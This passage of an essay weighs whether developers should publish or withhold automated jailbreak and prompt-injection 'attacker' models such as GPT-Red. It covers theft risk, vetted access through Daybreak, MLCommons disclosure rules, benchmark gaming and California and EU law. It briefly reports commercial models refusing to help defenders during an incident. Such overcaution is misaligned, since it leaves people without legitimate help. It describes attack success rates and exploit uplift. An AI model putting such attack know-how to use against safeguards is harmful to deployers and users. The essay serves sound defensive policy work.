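A stolen attacker model would be harder to find and shut down than a hacking tool like Cobalt Strike. Someone using Cobalt Strike needs a server that stays in contact with the hacked computers, and investigators can search the internet for such servers. Someone with a stolen attacker model can run it on a private machine and send out only the finished attacks. Cutting off that machine's internet connection wouldn't help much, since the criminal could move the model to another machine.

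Cobalt Strike is a less worrying precedent for models that stay on the developer's servers. Criminals can crack Cobalt Strike because customers install the program on their own machines, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive a copy of it.

### What developers publish and withhold

OpenAI has published GPT-Red's training method and some of its attacks but keeps the model itself in-house, out of reach of hostile users.

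Yu and colleagues withhold their attacker's parameters too, but they publish the trained defenders and a version of the attack archive with the operational details removed. Researchers who want the full archive must agree not to misuse it. The full archive is worth protecting because by the end of training it held successful attacks of all 120 types.

The paper is less clear about the code. It says in one passage that the team releases the training code, and in another that the team releases the defender's training code. If the release includes the attacker's code, anyone with a suitable machine could train a replacement for the withheld parameters. Even if it doesn't, the paper describes the method in enough detail that withholding the parameters would delay people from building an attacker more than it would prevent them.

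Other researchers publish more. Zou and colleagues and Chao and colleagues both released the code for their attacks, although neither method involves a trained attacker. People who submit attacks to the benchmark JailbreakBench must make them public so that others can reproduce the results, according to Maple and colleagues. Another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, however, restricts access to its data and releases it in numbered versions.

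| Project | What is public | What is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Method, results and sample attacks | The model |
| DACE | Defenders, code and a sanitised archive | The attacker's parameters and the full archive |
| MLCommons | Method, scoring rules, error rates and pooled results | Attack prompts, attack code and the names of the attacks |
| JailbreakBench | Attacks and judging method | No restriction on submitted attacks |
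| SORRY-Bench | Method and results | The dataset |

Publishing a benchmark's attacks can also make its scores misleading, because a developer can train a model to resist exactly those attacks and get a high score without making the model more robust. Maple and colleagues give this as a second reason, besides the risk of crime, for keeping their attacks secret.

#### The MLCommons criteria

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has published one of the more explicit sets of rules for these decisions. Maple and colleagues consider how severe a weakness is, whether an attack on one model works on others, how easily someone could use it at scale, whether developers can fix the weakness, and what further harm might follow. They distinguish between information that only shows a weakness exists and information that makes it much easier to exploit.

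By these criteria, there is a strong case for keeping GPT-Red's parameters secret. Anyone who had them could produce attacks in bulk, probably against many companies' agents, and no single developer could fix all the weaknesses those attacks exploited. Publishing a general description of the fake chain-of-thought attack is more reasonable, because other developers need it to test their own models and an outside team had already found the weakness independently.

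*CyberDualEval* shows how a developer could measure the second distinction. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. When the proof of concept had the highest danger rating, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with it and 15 without it, and MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 26 with it and 21 without it. At the next-highest rating, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks and MiMo's from 11 to 18. Both models also used far fewer tokens when they had a proof of concept. A developer could test a proposed release the same way, by measuring how much better a freely available model attacks with it than without it.

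MLCommons treats publication as irreversible and judges each item by the worst realistic harm instead of the most likely one. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish results for individual models, because knowledge is often what would-be attackers lack. It applied equal scrutiny to child sexual exploitation but plans to publish results for individual models once it can give margins of error, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

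The group shares its full evidence only with approved auditors and researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A reviewer with no ties to MLCommons would give outsiders more reason to trust the results.

### Vetted access under Daybreak Red

OpenAI doesn't offer GPT-Red to outsiders, but it offers its specialised hacking models through a programme called Daybreak. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes the programme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for work like reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised work that includes writing exploits.

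Before approving an applicant, OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and whether they could strengthen security more widely. Individual applicants must be at least 18. Users may test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they must sign legal statements and accept monitoring. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key since September 2026, which makes the accounts harder to steal.

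Companies that can't get access to these models can hire a company that has it. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) lists sixteen approved partners, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. A partner can use the models to attack a client's systems with the client's consent, but the client receives only the results. The safeguards depend on what the partner and client agree, and can include logging, human oversight and a fixed scope.

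Vetting reduces misuse but can't rule it out. An approved employee might turn dishonest, or a criminal might take over an account. Suppose each of the sixteen partners has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one partner does so is

1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 0.15

or about 15% a year. This would be an alarming figure if each partner had a copy of the parameters, because one leak would be permanent. With hosted access, OpenAI can close the account and use its logs to find out what the intruder did. The damage could still be serious, since Business Standard reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber has found more than 400 flaws in one operating system that could give an intruder greater control.

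Daybreak would be a natural template for sharing GPT-Red. OpenAI could test other developers' agents with GPT-Red and send them the findings. But those developers might not want a competitor to see their unreleased models, and OpenAI might not want to help competitors improve their models. An independent organisation that ran the tests on its own servers would avoid both problems, but it would have to protect GPT-Red as carefully as OpenAI does.

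### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The count combines a model's original training with any later training, so GPT-Red's total includes all the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not given a figure, but the law probably covers GPT-Red.

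A developer covered by these duties must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models and how it protects unreleased parameters. It must also send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes that model available to others, so the public may learn very little about an attacker model used only internally.

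SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary fraud by prompt injection would fall far below that threshold. A developer has to report stolen parameters as a safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

The European Union's AI Act mostly applies to models that a company puts on the European market. Its introductory text excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers GPT-Red. A regulator could answer that GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a company's further development of a model as part of the original model's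 life cycle, which might bring GPT-Red under the rules for GPT-5.5.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to protect a model's parameters throughout the model's life, unless people can already download a more capable one. They also agree to report serious security breaches, including stolen parameters, within five days. If someone stole GPT-Red and nobody was hurt, OpenAI might therefore have to tell the EU, while SB 53 wouldn't require it to tell California.

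### The case for publishing

If an attacker model stays secret, outsiders can't check its developer's claims about how well it works. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the contest in which GPT-Red outscored people, or find out exactly what the human score measures. This matters for safety as well as scientific credit, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red's failure to break a new model as evidence that the model is robust. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra and found a smaller improvement than OpenAI did in its own test.

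Small developers also benefit from open methods. Yu and colleagues used their open method to harden Qwen2.5-7B, a model that many small companies could afford to run. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 75% to 43%, and PAIR's from 44% to 18%. These are meaningful gains for a team with one machine, but an automated attacker that could send several messages still succeeded on 79% of requests.

Restrictions can hurt defenders. When Hugging Face responded to the July intrusion, commercial models refused to help with important parts of the work, so the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. A criminal who already had an uncensored model would not have had this delay. Publishing an attacker model could help honest testers more than criminals if the criminals already had something just as good.

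If a criminal independently finds a weakness that OpenAI has kept secret, the developers of other models may learn about it only from the victims.

### The case for restricting access

The arguments for openness apply much better to methods and small attackers than to GPT-Red's parameters. Criminals don't appear to have anything as good as GPT-Red, and OpenAI couldn't take the parameters back after publishing them. Their release would give a year of expert work to people who couldn't have done it themselves. Developers would learn about new weaknesses at the same time as criminals, and the owners of open-weight models and slowly updated products would take longest to respond.

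Outsiders can check a developer's claims without getting a copy of the attacker model. They could run it on the developer's premises, choose the targets and publish the results. Similarly, MLCommons lets approved auditors see evidence that it withholds from the public. This works only if the developer can't choose a friendly auditor or suppress a bad result.

Restricting access has a serious drawback, because it leaves a few rich companies in charge of the best testing. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, which helps those who can't afford its models. But OpenAI still decides who qualifies, and the credits don't buy access to GPT-Red. Competitors and researchers who criticise OpenAI have to rely on it to judge their applications fairly.

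Secrecy also makes a theft more damaging, because other companies' models remain vulnerable to GPT-Red's attacks while only OpenAI can train on them. OpenAI could reduce this danger by privately giving other developers examples of each new type of attack and time to train against them before publishing anything. Developers of open-weight models would need longer, since their users have to install the new version themselves.

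The evidence favours publishing methods, defender models, and any attacker models that can do little more than free tools, while keeping the parameters of the strongest attackers on secure servers. Other developers and independent testers should be able to use those attackers on systems they are authorised to test, and someone other than the attacker's owner should decide who gets access. Developers should review the restrictions regularly, because once criminals can download an equally good attacker, keeping an old one secret mainly hurts the people who would have used it for defence.
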